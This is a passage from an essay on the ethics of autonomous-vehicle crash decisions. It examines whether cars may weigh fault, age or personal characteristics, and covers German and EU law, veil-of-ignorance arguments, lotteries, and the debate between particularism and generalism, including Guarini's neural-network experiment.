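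This calculation divides the responsibility term by the number of road users, as the Bayes term does. The published formula omits that division, so taken literally it would subtract 0.8*r*, and the original choice would reverse at *r* = 0.625. But any *r* above 0.5 would then subtract more than B's whole share of the average, which contradicts the term's stated purpose.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner's use of ethical principles. One of its objections, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), was that the principles can directly oppose each other. They do in this case, because the responsibility term favours hitting B and every other term favours hitting A.

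The planner is more willing to let fault outweigh the number of people harmed. If we count only the three students and Sven, and assume the same harm to anyone the truck hits, the equality and maximin terms are the same whether it hits one person or three, so the Bayes and responsibility terms determine the choice. The truck then spares Sven if the students' *r* is above two-thirds. At an *r* of 0.9, one innocent person would count for as much as ten people at fault. Kauppinen sets no such ratio. He says only that the duty to shift a risk onto those who created it can give way to other considerations, such as averting a catastrophe.

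### What the simulations tested

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The car's own risk was similar under their planner and the selfish one, but the highest risks to other people were significantly lower under theirs, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The harm that simulated accidents caused to other road users as a group was about the same under these two planners, though there were few accidents to compare.

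These results are not evidence for counting fault, because the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) used a survey to set the weights of the principles. The results chapter has headings covering the other four principles but none for responsibility.

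Some later planners have no responsibility term. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained driving software by trial and error in a simulator built on recorded traffic. They kept the Munich planner's harm formula and its Bayes, equality and maximin terms, but left out responsibility. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's own perspective. A driver who has the car in her blind spot, for example, can predict its movements with less certainty than its own software can. In 683 simulated scenarios, compared with a car that estimated risk only from its own perspective, their car reduced the risk to each other road user by 8 to 22 per cent by taking on 7 to 9 per cent more itself. Their risk formulas do not include who is at fault.

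Geisslinger and colleagues include the responsibility term partly because pedestrians may start stepping in front of self-driving cars once they know the cars will stop. The term might discourage this, but a simulation in which nobody reacts to the car cannot show whether it would.

### Objections to counting fault

It seems monstrous for a car to kill B over an offence that usually brings a fine. Kauppinen's distinction between liability and desert provides a reply. The car will hit somebody, so it is choosing whether A, who waited for the green light, should be hit in B's place, rather than setting a penalty for B's offence. This is a good reply when A and B would suffer about equally, but a large discount would also allow much greater harm to B than A would have faced. At an *r* of 0.9, a car that considered only average risk would choose near-certain death for B over a one-in-ten chance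 of death for A. Kauppinen, following McMahan, accepts that liability comes in degrees and that an innocent person should sometimes share the burden. He thinks a pedestrian should be willing to lose a finger if that lets the careful driver lose a leg instead of his life. For an ordinary jaywalker, this supports a small discount at most.

Fault is also hard to detect in practice. The students and the lost runners may look much the same to a camera, since in both cases three men jump a barrier and land in the road. The human drivers in Kauppinen's examples can tell what has happened from the men's appearance and from what they know about parties and marathons. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life, but they reply that a planner has to work with the information it can reasonably obtain, and that imperfect ethical software is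 better than none. Kauppinen thinks self-driving cars would probably save lives overall while killing some people who were not liable. He suggests that human drivers might take over where there are many pedestrians, even if that means more accidents.

A car could also avoid judging fault by braking in its lane. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues on technical grounds that cars should by default brake in a crash rather than swerve. This would often produce the result Kauppinen wants, because the person who caused the emergency by stepping out is usually in front of the car. Ricky's truck would hit the students and miss Sven. But it would also hit the lost runners, and the man the other two pushed into the road. Braking by default is defensible because it is simple and predictable, but it doesn't reliably spare people who aren't responsible.

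Another worry is that B was just unlucky. Thousands of people cross on red every day and get home safely, and B did nothing worse than they did. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin similarly argue that a passenger whose self-driving car crashes has done the same as every other user and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may show that a person is not to blame, but that liability does not require blame. On this view, B is no worse than the other jaywalkers but should be compared with A, who did not take the risk. If the loss were only money, it would be fairer for all the jaywalkers to share it through a common fund, but they cannot share a death, so the choice is still between A and B.

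It may also seem that the car would be punishing B without a hearing. A defender can answer that punishment is aimed at the offender, whereas the car would avoid B if it could do so without hitting A. This answer fits Kauppinen's argument from fairness, but it fits badly with the hope that the responsibility term will deter people from stepping out, because threatening people with harm to make them obey the law is much closer to punishment. Even without that aim, B could die because of a mistaken finding that nobody had a chance to correct. The manufacturer could publish the rule in advance and rely only on facts that the car can record, such as the colour of the light. Investigators could then check the finding, but only after B had been hit.

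An eight-year-old who runs after a ball or a person with dementia who wanders into the road may not understand the danger, and so would not meet Kauppinen's conditions for liability. But a car would have to recognise such people in order to excuse them. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age out of their estimate of harm, and their test for rule-breaking does not distinguish children from adults. A system that counted conduct but ignored age would hold a child's mistake against her as much as an adult's. Designers who want to count conduct fairly may therefore have to let the car use a personal feature, at least as an excuse. Alternatively, they could apply the discount only to drivers, who are nearly all old enough to hold a licence.

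## Rules that leave personal facts out

If a car considers people's conduct, fairness may require it to consider their age too, and each fact designers add seems to require others. An exclusion rule avoids this by barring some or all of these facts from the start. Germany has such a rule in its traffic law, and German judges, lawyers and ethicists have supplied much of the argument for it.

### Equal worth and the hijacked aircraft

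In 2005 Germany gave its air force the power to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if the hijackers were about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down in February 2006. Article 1 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, makes human dignity inviolable, and the court held that the state would violate the dignity of the passengers and crew by treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others. They would probably have died within minutes anyway, but the court held that a life has the same protection however long it is likely to last. The case was about the state's power to kill, but the court's point about equal protection also counts against a car that spares an 8-year-old over an 80-year-old because the child has more years to lose.

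The legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?"), describes how the argument applies to traffic. German lawyers hold that nobody may be treated as a mere object, means or replaceable quantity, and that all people are equally valuable. If the law allowed algorithms to decide who lives and who dies, people could take this as official approval of the idea that some lives are worth less. A published rule that cars steer towards the older person would insult every 80-year-old in the country, though hardly any of them would ever be in that situation.

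Two ideas can support leaving personal facts out, and they lead to different rules. If every life has equal worth, a car may not give one person less weight than another, but it may still count lives and save five people rather than one. If nobody may use a person as a means of saving others, then turning a car onto one person to save five is also wrong. A rule that excludes age or sex needs only the idea of equal worth.

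A defender of fair innings would answer that age affects how strong a person's claim is, not what the person is worth. A doctor can give the only available kidney to the younger of two patients without thinking less of the older one. This answer is reasonable in a hospital, where the older patient dies of a disease. It is less convincing on the road, where the car would choose to kill B because B is old.

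### A driver's reflex and a manufacturer's policy

Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist, sat on the German government's ethics commission on automated driving. In the Technical University of Munich's interview *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, he held that a manufacturer may not program a car with an instruction such as "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame". He discussed the case of a driver who, like many, would probably swerve away from a child even if an older person stood on the other side. A programmer, unlike a driver choosing in the moment, decides in advance how a system will treat people.

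German criminal law may excuse a driver who kills one person to save several. In 1951 the lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a runaway freight car heading for a crowded passenger train. A railway official switches the points and sends it into a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable. He was asking whether a court should punish one man afterwards for what he did under terrible pressure, and a court can excuse an act without recommending it to others. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) makes the same distinction. It says that the driver acts unlawfully but perhaps not culpably, and that a programmer cannot simply turn such retrospective judgements into instructions. The programmer has months to think, is in no danger, and chooses for every car of that model.

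The commission also worried about freedom. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff, but in an automated car somebody else would have made that choice for him, perhaps correctly. This worry applies to every programmed answer, including "spare the larger group", so it doesn't show that age should be left out. It supports programming as few life-and-death choices as possible. But writing a policy in advance also lets people read it, object to it and have it changed, which nobody can do with a driver's reflex.

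Predictability is a better argument for leaving personal facts out. If a car ignores who is in the road, people can predict what it will do from its position and the road layout, and an investigator can check afterwards whether it did. The Ethics Commission accepted a somewhat crude rule for a similar reason. Its Rule 7 requires cars to damage property rather than injure people, although the commission knew that hitting a road tanker could spill oil and that other damage could cut off a city's electricity. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

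Excluding personal facts also helps prevent abuse. A car can use someone's health, job or criminal record only if somebody supplies the data. In a commentary on moral decisions by machines, Esposito (2019) raised the possibility that a Chinese-made car might have access to social-scoring data that American carmakers lack, and asked whether better-informed decisions should let one system overrule another. Once cars receive such data, a government could lower the priority of its critics, and a manufacturer could sell higher priority to its customers. Under an exclusion rule, nobody has a reason to connect the data. This argument is strong for records but weak for anything a camera can see, such as that a person is very small, because the car needs no database to detect it.

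### Not knowing which person one will be

A different argument is based on what people would agree to if they did not know how the choice would affect them. The philosopher John Rawls made this device famous as the *veil of ignorance*. People behind the veil know general facts about the world but not their own place in it, so they cannot favour themselves. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier used a similar device, in which each person assumes an equal chance of being anyone.

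Suppose the car must take one of two paths, one with a single person on it and the other with five. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six survives with probability 5/6 if the car spares the five, and 1/6 if it spares the one. A self-interested person behind the veil would therefore choose the rule that spares the five, and everyone else would too, because they all face the same odds.

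Suppose again that A and B are on the two paths, and that A would lose about seventy years of life and B about ten. Someone who might be either has a 1/2 chance of surviving whichever rule the car follows, so the chance of survival gives no reason to prefer one. But sparing A gives this person a 1/2 chance of seventy years, or 35 on average, while tossing a coin gives an average of 20 and sparing B an average of 5. A person behind the veil who cares about years of life will therefore want the car to spare A, the child.

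The two ways of counting can also give different answers about whether to spare the larger group. If the one person is 8 and the other five are all 80, sparing the five gives someone behind the veil a 5/6 chance of ten more years, or 8.3 years on average. Sparing the child gives a 1/6 chance of seventy more years, or 11.7 on average. Someone behind the veil would therefore choose the five to get the best chance of surviving today, but the child to get the most years on average. Not knowing which of the six one is doesn't determine which of these goals to prefer.

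If the people behind the veil did not know that the six differ in age, age could not affect their choice. But they would also choose differently if they did not know that one group was larger, and the argument for sparing the five depends on their knowing this. Hiding ages while revealing numbers therefore needs a separate justification, such as the idea that everyone has an equal claim to live through today.

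The Ethics Commission used a more demanding version of this argument, which better supports excluding age. It held that programming cars to minimise the number of victims may be acceptable if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. The programming would then have been in the interest even of the people it later kills, before anyone knew who they would be. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest although it harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. A rule that spares the larger group could meet this condition, because an 8-year-old and an 80-year-old might be equally likely to be in that group. Sparing the younger person would fail it, because that lowers the risk to today's children by raising the risk to today's 80-year-olds.

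Even the rule that spares the larger group may fail the condition in practice. A courier who nearly always rides alone might be the single person in nine out of ten such crashes. She would survive one in ten of them if cars always spared the five, and five in ten if they tossed a coin. Automated cars probably still make her safer overall than human drivers would, because they brake better and prevent many ordinary accidents. That is a reason to allow automated cars, but it doesn't support the rule, because cars that tossed a coin could brake just as well.

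### Counting, defaults and lots

A system that may not use personal facts can still count people. It would then spare five people rather than one, but it needs a further procedure when there is one person on each side. Lütge pointed out in the Technical University of Munich interview that a car should not kill one person to avoid merely grazing several, so the car also has to estimate how badly it would hurt each person. An estimate that took account of frailty would indirectly depend on age. The Munich trajectory planner avoids this by leaving personal features out of its estimate.

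A fixed default, such as braking hard in the lane, needs even less information, and nobody selects a victim. But it will sometimes kill five people straight ahead when swerving would have killed only one. If the group of five is ahead half the time, the default kills three people per crash on average, the same as a coin toss.

The third possibility is to draw lots. The best-known argument for it is *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) by the philosopher John Taurek, who took up Foot's example of the scarce drug that could save either one patient or five. Taurek thought that if the drug belonged to the one, that patient could keep it without wronging the five, because none of them stands to lose more than he does. A friend could give it to him for the same reason. Taurek concluded that the larger number alone does not oblige anybody to save the five, since no one would suffer more than one death.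 He said he would toss a coin if he had no special ties to any of the six, to give each of them an even chance.

The usual reply to Taurek, from Kamm and Scanlon, starts with one person on each side, where a coin toss seems right. Then a second person joins one side. If a coin toss is still right, the newcomer's presence has changed nothing, and the newcomer can complain that the decision gave their life no weight. To give it weight, the decision-maker has to let it break the tie. Taurek did allow that the captain of a publicly owned rescue ship may have to save the larger group, if everyone had an interest in that policy beforehand. This exception matters for machines because a manufacturer that sets a policy for a million cars seems closer to the captain than to the friend.

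A *weighted lottery* is a compromise in which each of the six people gets one ticket, and if any of the five wins, the car spares all five. The five therefore have a 5/6 chance of being spared, and the one has a 1/6 chance. Valena Reich, writing as a philosophy student at King's College London, argues that saving the one is permissible if such a lottery chooses that person.

| Procedure | Each of the five survives | The one survives | Someone who might be any of the six survives | Average deaths |
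|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always spare the five | 100% | 0% | 83% | 1 |
| Weighted lottery | 83% | 17% | 72% | 1.7 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3 |

Someone behind the veil who wants the best overall chance of survival will choose the top row. Rawls distrusted such reasoning and thought that people should judge by the worst position they might end up in. Here the worst-placed person's chances of survival are 0, 17 and 50 per cent, so Rawls might seem committed to the coin toss, even though it would lead to two more deaths per crash, on average, than the top row.

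The business ethicist Tobey Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, defends a procedure of this intermediate kind for cars. She compares four options: killing fewer people, protecting the passengers, giving everyone equal concern for survival, and recognising everyone's interests. She rejects killing fewer people solely because they are fewer, since that disrespects the humanity of the individuals in the smaller group. In a summary of an earlier draft, she describes the alternative as dividing the risk of harm among everyone exposed to it, so that a car will probably, but not automatically, kill fewer people. Counting each person's interest as one-sixth gives the middle row of the table.

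The main question about this proposal is whether giving the one person a 17 per cent chance of survival justifies its disadvantages. On average, it leads to two-thirds of a death more per crash than always sparing the five, and the one person usually dies anyway. He does gain something, since nobody decided in advance that his interest would never count. But the five can object that each of their risks of death rose from 0 to 17 per cent to give him only that. Drawing lots also makes the car's behaviour harder to predict, which gives up one of the main advantages of a simple rule. These objections mostly disappear when there is one person on each side, because a draw then causes no additional deaths.

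### The German rules for cars

Germany's Ethics Commission, chaired by former Constitutional Court judge Udo Di Fabio, had fourteen members, among them philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a bishop. Rule 8 of its report covers what the commission called genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The commission held that these depend on the particular situation and on unpredictable behaviour, so programmers cannot settle them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It added that no system can replace a responsible driver's capacity for moral judgement, and it recommended a public agency to collect the lessons of real accidents.

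Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Finally, it forbids people who take part in creating traffic risks from sacrificing people who do not.

The two middle parts are hard to combine, and the commission reported that its members did not fully agree on how to do it. It asked for further study. The commission thought lawmakers should follow the aircraft judgment, but suggested that the judgment does not cover cars, because a programmer does not know who the victims will be. Lütge made the same point in the interview, saying that the passengers on the plane could be identified. The commission still refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It made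 an exception for cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them to save. In those cases, it seemed reasonable to the commission to choose the course that kills the fewest people.

The car that must steer left or right falls under the exception, because everyone on either path is already in danger. With five people on one side and one on the other, the commission leaned towards sparing the five. The refusal would apply if the car were heading straight for the five and could save them only by turning onto a footpath where one man was walking. This distinction is close to the one Foot draws between the tram driver and the judge.

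Parliament adopted only some of this. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill, became law almost unchanged in July 2021. Under section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weight those lives further by personal characteristics.

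The Act neither includes the ban on offsetting victims nor requires cars to save the larger number. A manufacturer could argue that the duty to reduce harm supports sparing the five, but an opponent could answer that the constitution overrides this duty. The Act therefore leaves the choice largely to manufacturers, which is odd given that a government commission could not agree on the question.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ministry's decree on approving such cars, adds some technical detail and a rule about occupants. If a car can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it may not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its occupants. Lawyers call this the Mercedes rule because it was a response to a Mercedes representative's statement that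 the company's cars would put their occupants first.

| Question | Ethics Commission, 2017 | Road Traffic Act and decree, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| May age, sex or health count? | No | No |
| May a car kill one person to save several? | Not by offsetting victims, but possibly if all are already in danger | No specific rule |
| May a car put its occupants first? | It need not sacrifice them, but may not sacrifice people outside traffic for them | No |

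The European Union adopted similar rules in August 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles. The rules forbid weighting by personal characteristics and favouring the people inside the car. A separate clause asks that the car take the vulnerability of road users into account. This presumably refers to how people are travelling, since a cyclist is easier to hurt than someone in a van. But a child is also more vulnerable than an adult, and a rider without a helmet more vulnerable than one with a helmet. A car that applied the clause to individuals would be using facts excluded by the ban on weighting by personal characteristics, and would again hit the rider who wore a helmet.

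### Whether conduct is a personal characteristic

If B threw the crate into the road, it is unclear whether German law lets the car consider this. The Act refers to "personal characteristics" (*persönliche Merkmale*) without listing any. The examples in the commission's Rule 9 all describe what people are rather than what they have done, and crossing on red is not a characteristic in ordinary German or English. The last part of Rule 9 also requires a distinction that depends partly on conduct, since people usually become involved in a traffic risk by choosing to drive, ride or step into the road.

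The aircraft judgment also supports this reading. The Constitutional Court held that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because the state treats an attacker as a responsible person when it makes him bear the consequences of his own free decision. The court struck down that part of the law too, but only because the federal government lacked the power to use the armed forces in this way. The dignity argument protects passengers because they are innocent, so it does not rule out treating people differently when they are not. This does not mean that a car may kill a jaywalker, since a jaywalker is not attacking anyone.

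The 2022 decree from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires a car to detect other road users and uninvolved third parties, assess their behaviour, predict what they will do next, and choose a manoeuvre accordingly. The assessment is a basis for prediction, not for blame. To work out where B will be in a second, a car may register that B is running across on red, but this alone does not permit it to value B's life less.

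An old conviction is much more like a characteristic than the crate is, because it stays with B and has no connection with the emergency. If the purpose of the Act is to stop cars from grading people, sorting them by their past would defeat that purpose as surely as sorting them by age. The Act therefore most plausibly bars the car from considering the conviction but leaves open whether it may consider who created the danger. The bill's rules on data fit this reading. The Bundesregierung listed thirteen kinds of data that the car's keeper must store when accidents and near-accidents occur, such as position, speed and weather, and none of them describes the people outside the car.

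### Hospital triage and social scores

Germany has also tried an exclusion rule for hospitals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses asked the Constitutional Court to require protection for them in case intensive care ran short. The court ruled in their favor in December 2021, finding a risk that doctors would take a disability as a sign of a poor chance of survival. It held that parliament had breached its duty to protect disabled people from that risk, but it did not object to choosing patients by their chance of surviving the current illness.

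Parliament amended the Infection Protection Act a year later. The amendment allowed doctors to choose between patients only by their current and short-term probability of survival, and barred them from disadvantaging anyone on grounds such as disability, frailty, age, ethnic origin or sex. Two patients aged 25 and 75 with the same chance of surviving the illness would have ranked equally, whereas the complete lives system would put the younger patient first. Other illnesses could count only if they considerably reduced the short-term chance of survival, because a diagnosis could otherwise let one of the barred grounds affect the choice indirectly.

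Doctors challenged these provisions, and in September 2025 the court struck them down. It held that they interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament lacked the power to enact them, because its power to legislate to contain an epidemic does not extend to allocating treatment during one. The court did not rule that the criteria were wrong. Germany's states can now pass their own rules, and the duty to protect disabled patients that the court recognised in 2021 still applies.

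European law restricts the use of records of past behaviour more broadly. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned *social scoring* by companies as well as public authorities. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

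A hospital that ranked patients by a citizenship score would clearly fall under the ban. A system that responded only to B having just crossed on red would not, because it would be responding to a single act in the situation where it took place. B's conviction is less clear, since one entry in a register is not obviously a score. The Act leaves most requirements for vehicle safety systems to the separate law on vehicle approval. A car that spared whoever had the better social score would therefore be easier to challenge under the 2022 approval rules than under the Act, because those rules prohibit weighting by personal characteristics whether or not anyone has turned them into a score.

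### Treating unlike cases alike

Critics of exclusion rules accept that like cases deserve like treatment, but point out that the cases are often not alike. A car that ignores everything about B will treat B the same whether B threw a crate or fainted at the kerb. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, bring this objection against harm minimisation. They discuss a theory on which self-interested people would all agree to a rule that minimises harm, and argue that any acceptable rule must also distinguish people involved in a crash from people who are not. A rule that counts only injuries would let a car leave the road and hit one person at a café table to spare two who had been racing.

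The veil of ignorance has trouble with this case because people can choose whether to race. With age, it makes sense to assign an equal chance to being 8 or 80, since nobody can choose between them. But someone behind the veil who knows she can choose not to race might prefer a rule that protects people at café tables, because she could then make herself safer by staying out of races. A rule that considers only the number of people wouldn't give her that option.

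One reply is that differences such as age are real but irrelevant, because A and B are each a person with an equal claim not to be killed. This seems right for sex, religion and wealth, and few people would now disagree. But the fair innings argument is that age does matter, so the reply can't simply assume that it doesn't and has to rest on the points about dignity and equal risk. The reply is hard to accept in the crate case, because whether B created the danger seems to matter to who should bear it.

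Defenders can also concede that a difference matters but argue that a machine should still ignore it. Courts similarly keep relevant evidence from a jury because jurors would misuse it. The car cannot reliably tell the prank from the fainting fit, B cannot contest its finding, and a manufacturer allowed to use one fact about people will want to use more. Particularists object that any fixed rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. Defenders can accept this if a car using its own judgement would be wrong more often. But this argument depends on what machines can recognise and who controls them, so it justifies different exclusions in different settings. It is a good reason for a car to ignore a criminal record, but a weaker reason for a hospital to ignore something doctors have had two days to check. It gives no reason to ignore the difference between the footpath and the road, which is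 already on the car's map.

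## Judging each case on its own facts

An exclusion rule bars a fact from every decision, and a fixed list of permitted facts gives each fact the same role every time. *Particularists* challenge both because they think moral judgement does not rest on general principles, while *generalists* think it does. Philosophers developed this dispute with human beings in mind, but it matters to designers because they have to decide how a machine will treat a fact before they know what other facts will come with it.

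### Two reasons for running into the road

Suppose the car must hit either A, who was crossing on green, or B, who ran into the road. If B did it on a dare, running into the road seems to count against B. But if B did it to pull a child clear of the traffic, the same fact counts in B's favour, since B is in danger only because of an attempt to save a life.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, calls this *holism* about reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defines it as the view that a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason for the opposite. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Likewise, the fact that an act is illegal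 is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life, it can be a reason to do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains particularists' terms for facts that change how another fact counts. A remark's humour is a reason to make it only if the audience will appreciate the joke, so a receptive audience is an *enabler*. The remark's offensiveness may be a *defeater*, which means its humour is no longer a reason at all. A gloomy mood that needs lifting is an *intensifier*, because it strengthens the reason to make the remark. In B's case, B's ability to stay on the pavement is an enabler, because running out would not count against someone who had been pushed. If B knew that a lorry was close behind, that knowledge is an intensifier. The child's danger defeats the reason against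 B and also creates one in B's favour.

The alternative view that running into the road always counts slightly against a person, but that saving a child outweighs it, has a consequence hardly anybody would accept. Suppose two people are pulling a child out of a car's path. One was already crossing on green, and the other ran out from the pavement to help. On this view, other things being equal, the car should hit the one who ran out to help.

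Holism does not by itself refute exclusion rules. A principle can be a *standard*, which explains why acts are right or wrong, or a *guide*, which helps people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is useless as advice, whereas an investor can follow "hold a varied portfolio". A particularist could deny that there are any moral standards and still want cars to follow a simple guide. To reject the guide as well, she has to argue that following it leads to worse decisions than judging each case on its own facts. Dancy thinks this is true of morally sensitive people, for whom principles are at best crutches and may lead to mistakes. Whether it is true of a car depends on how well the car can judge cases.

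### Ross's duties and longer principles

Generalists have two main replies. The more modest one goes back to W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that there are several duties, such as gratitude, each of which always counts for something but can be outweighed by another. Philosophers now call such duties *pro tanto*. Ross did not think there were useful exceptionless principles about what to do once all the duties are considered together, so someone has to weigh them afresh in each case. In the dare version, fairness to A counts against B and nothing counts in B's favour. Fairness to A still counts against B in the rescue version, but gratitude and the value of helping others are much stronger.

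Dancy rejects even this, because he denies that fairness to A must count against the rescuer at all. He and Ross would seldom reach different verdicts on B, but they agree that no formula determines how to weigh the considerations, which is a difficulty for a machine. The Munich trajectory planner, which discounts the risk to people who break traffic rules, resembles Ross's scheme in adding up several considerations. But its designers fix the weights in advance, whereas Ross would weigh the considerations anew in each case.

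*Neither Generalism nor Particularism* defends generalists against Dancy's charge that they ignore the details, using Kant as its example. Kant held that suicide is always wrong, but he also asked whether a man who throws himself to certain death to save his country is committing suicide. Someone has to judge whether the rule covers the case. No further rule can settle this, because applying that rule would need judgement too. In a machine, some component has to make this judgement. If the designers write "people who recklessly create a danger should bear it", another part of the software must still decide whether B was reckless.

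The more ambitious reply is to write the exceptions into the principle: running into the road counts against people unless they do it to help someone in danger. Particularists answer that the exceptions have exceptions too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing, which is wrong except in self-defence, but is still wrong if the self-defence is excessive. In the same way, we might not excuse B if the child's mother already had hold of her and B ran out only to be filmed as a hero. But we might excuse B if B could not see the mother.

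Generalists such as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that reasons vary with context but argue that principles are still possible, because the variation may follow a pattern. In their view, people could not judge new cases as well as they do unless a finite number of facts mattered and a finite number of other facts changed their effect in regular ways. Some philosophers reply that people's practical wisdom may be more limited than this argument assumes.

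### What the exceptions cost

A rule that scores people by adding up weighted facts needs extra weights to handle exceptions. Suppose each person starts at zero, and a higher score means a stronger claim to protection. B should score −2 for running into the road when nobody needs help. A child's being in danger has a weight of 0, because it should make no difference to B's score if B stays on the pavement. Adding the two gives −2 for running out to save the child, but the right score might be +3. To reach +3, the rule needs an extra weight of +5 that applies when both facts are present.

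Ten yes-or-no facts can combine into 1,024 (2^10) possible cases. A rule that treats each fact separately needs only ten weights. Allowing every pair of facts to interact adds another 45, one for each pair. The exception about the mother involves three facts at once, and allowing for every group of three would add 120 more.

| Yes-or-no facts | Possible cases | Weights for single facts | Extra weights for pairs | Extra weights for groups of three |
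|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 435 | 4,060 |

If ten facts can interact in groups of every size, the rule needs 1,023 weights and a starting score, so it is no shorter than a list of verdicts for all 1,024 cases. The row for twenty facts is more realistic for a dilemma, since there could be ten facts about A and ten about B.

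A computer can easily store 45 extra weights, or even a million, but each weight is a moral judgement that somebody has to make and defend. One of the 45 might represent how far being a child excuses crossing on red, and another how far being a child matters when the car's brakes have failed. Generalists can hope that most of the weights are zero. If only five pairs interact, the rule is short enough to publish and argue about. If particularists are right, designers can never be sure they have found every interaction, because a new case may always reveal another.

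Training a system on examples avoids setting the weights by hand, but there are still too many possible cases for the examples to cover. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million possible cases, each needing at least one human verdict. A trained system must therefore judge most cases by their similarity to the examples, and it needs some way of telling which similarities matter.

### Guarini's neural network

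Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against particularists that right actions must have something in common, because otherwise nobody could learn to apply the word "right" to new cases. Dancy answered that people can learn from typical examples. We recognise a penguin as a bird, for instance, because it is similar enough to typical birds, which fly and have feathers. He also suggested that neural networks might show how this works. A *neural network* is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Perhaps such a program could extend its verdicts to new cases without using any general principle.

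The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), using a small network that classified 326 cases as permissible or impermissible. In every case, one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die, and most cases also include a motive, a consequence or both. For example, the correct answer is "impermissible" when Jill kills Jack to make money, and "permissible" when she kills him in self-defence and to defend innocent people, many of whom survive as a result. The network processes each case phrase by phrase and builds a description of it in 24 internal numbers. These numbers place the case in a 24-dimensional space, where similar cases tend to lie close together.

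Guarini based one case on Thomson's argument about abortion, in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. He trained the network to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. In his case, Jill kills Jack to escape such a burden and thereby avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as he had trained it to, but its internal representation of the case was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones.

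His explanation is that escaping the burden and keeping her privacy still counted towards permissibility even though killing outweighed them, just as Ross's duties still count when they are outweighed. Guarini concludes that we can usefully describe the network as following *contributory standards*, principles on which a feature counts for or against an act without settling the matter, although nobody had written these into the program. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he also doubts that Dancy's view can explain why people find some cases more alike than others. He gives a central role to standards that are *surveyable*, meaning limited in length and complexity, and sees surveyable contributory standards as attempts to put into words how cases are alike.

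These results weaken Dancy's suggestion, because a system that learns from cases without explicit rules may still contain something like principles. But the results are weak evidence about morality itself, because Guarini chose the cases and the correct answers, and a network trained on answers that fit contributory standards will probably come to reflect those standards. He calls the network a crude, toy-like approximation. It also cannot give reasons for its answers, which would be a serious drawback if one of those answers were that a car should hit B.

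### Moral sensitivity and language models

Some philosophers think no network of this kind could be good enough. Joris Graff made the case in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2024). He draws on John McDowell and other followers of Aristotle, who think a good person knows what to do by recognising which features of a situation matter and how, without a code that spells it out. Graff calls this skill *moral sensitivity*. He argues that a machine with fixed rules is too rigid to have it, and that a machine that learns from examples may generalise from them in the wrong way because it does not share the human life that teaches people which similarities count. He allows that machines might still do well enough in limited areas of public life, which require less of this skill.

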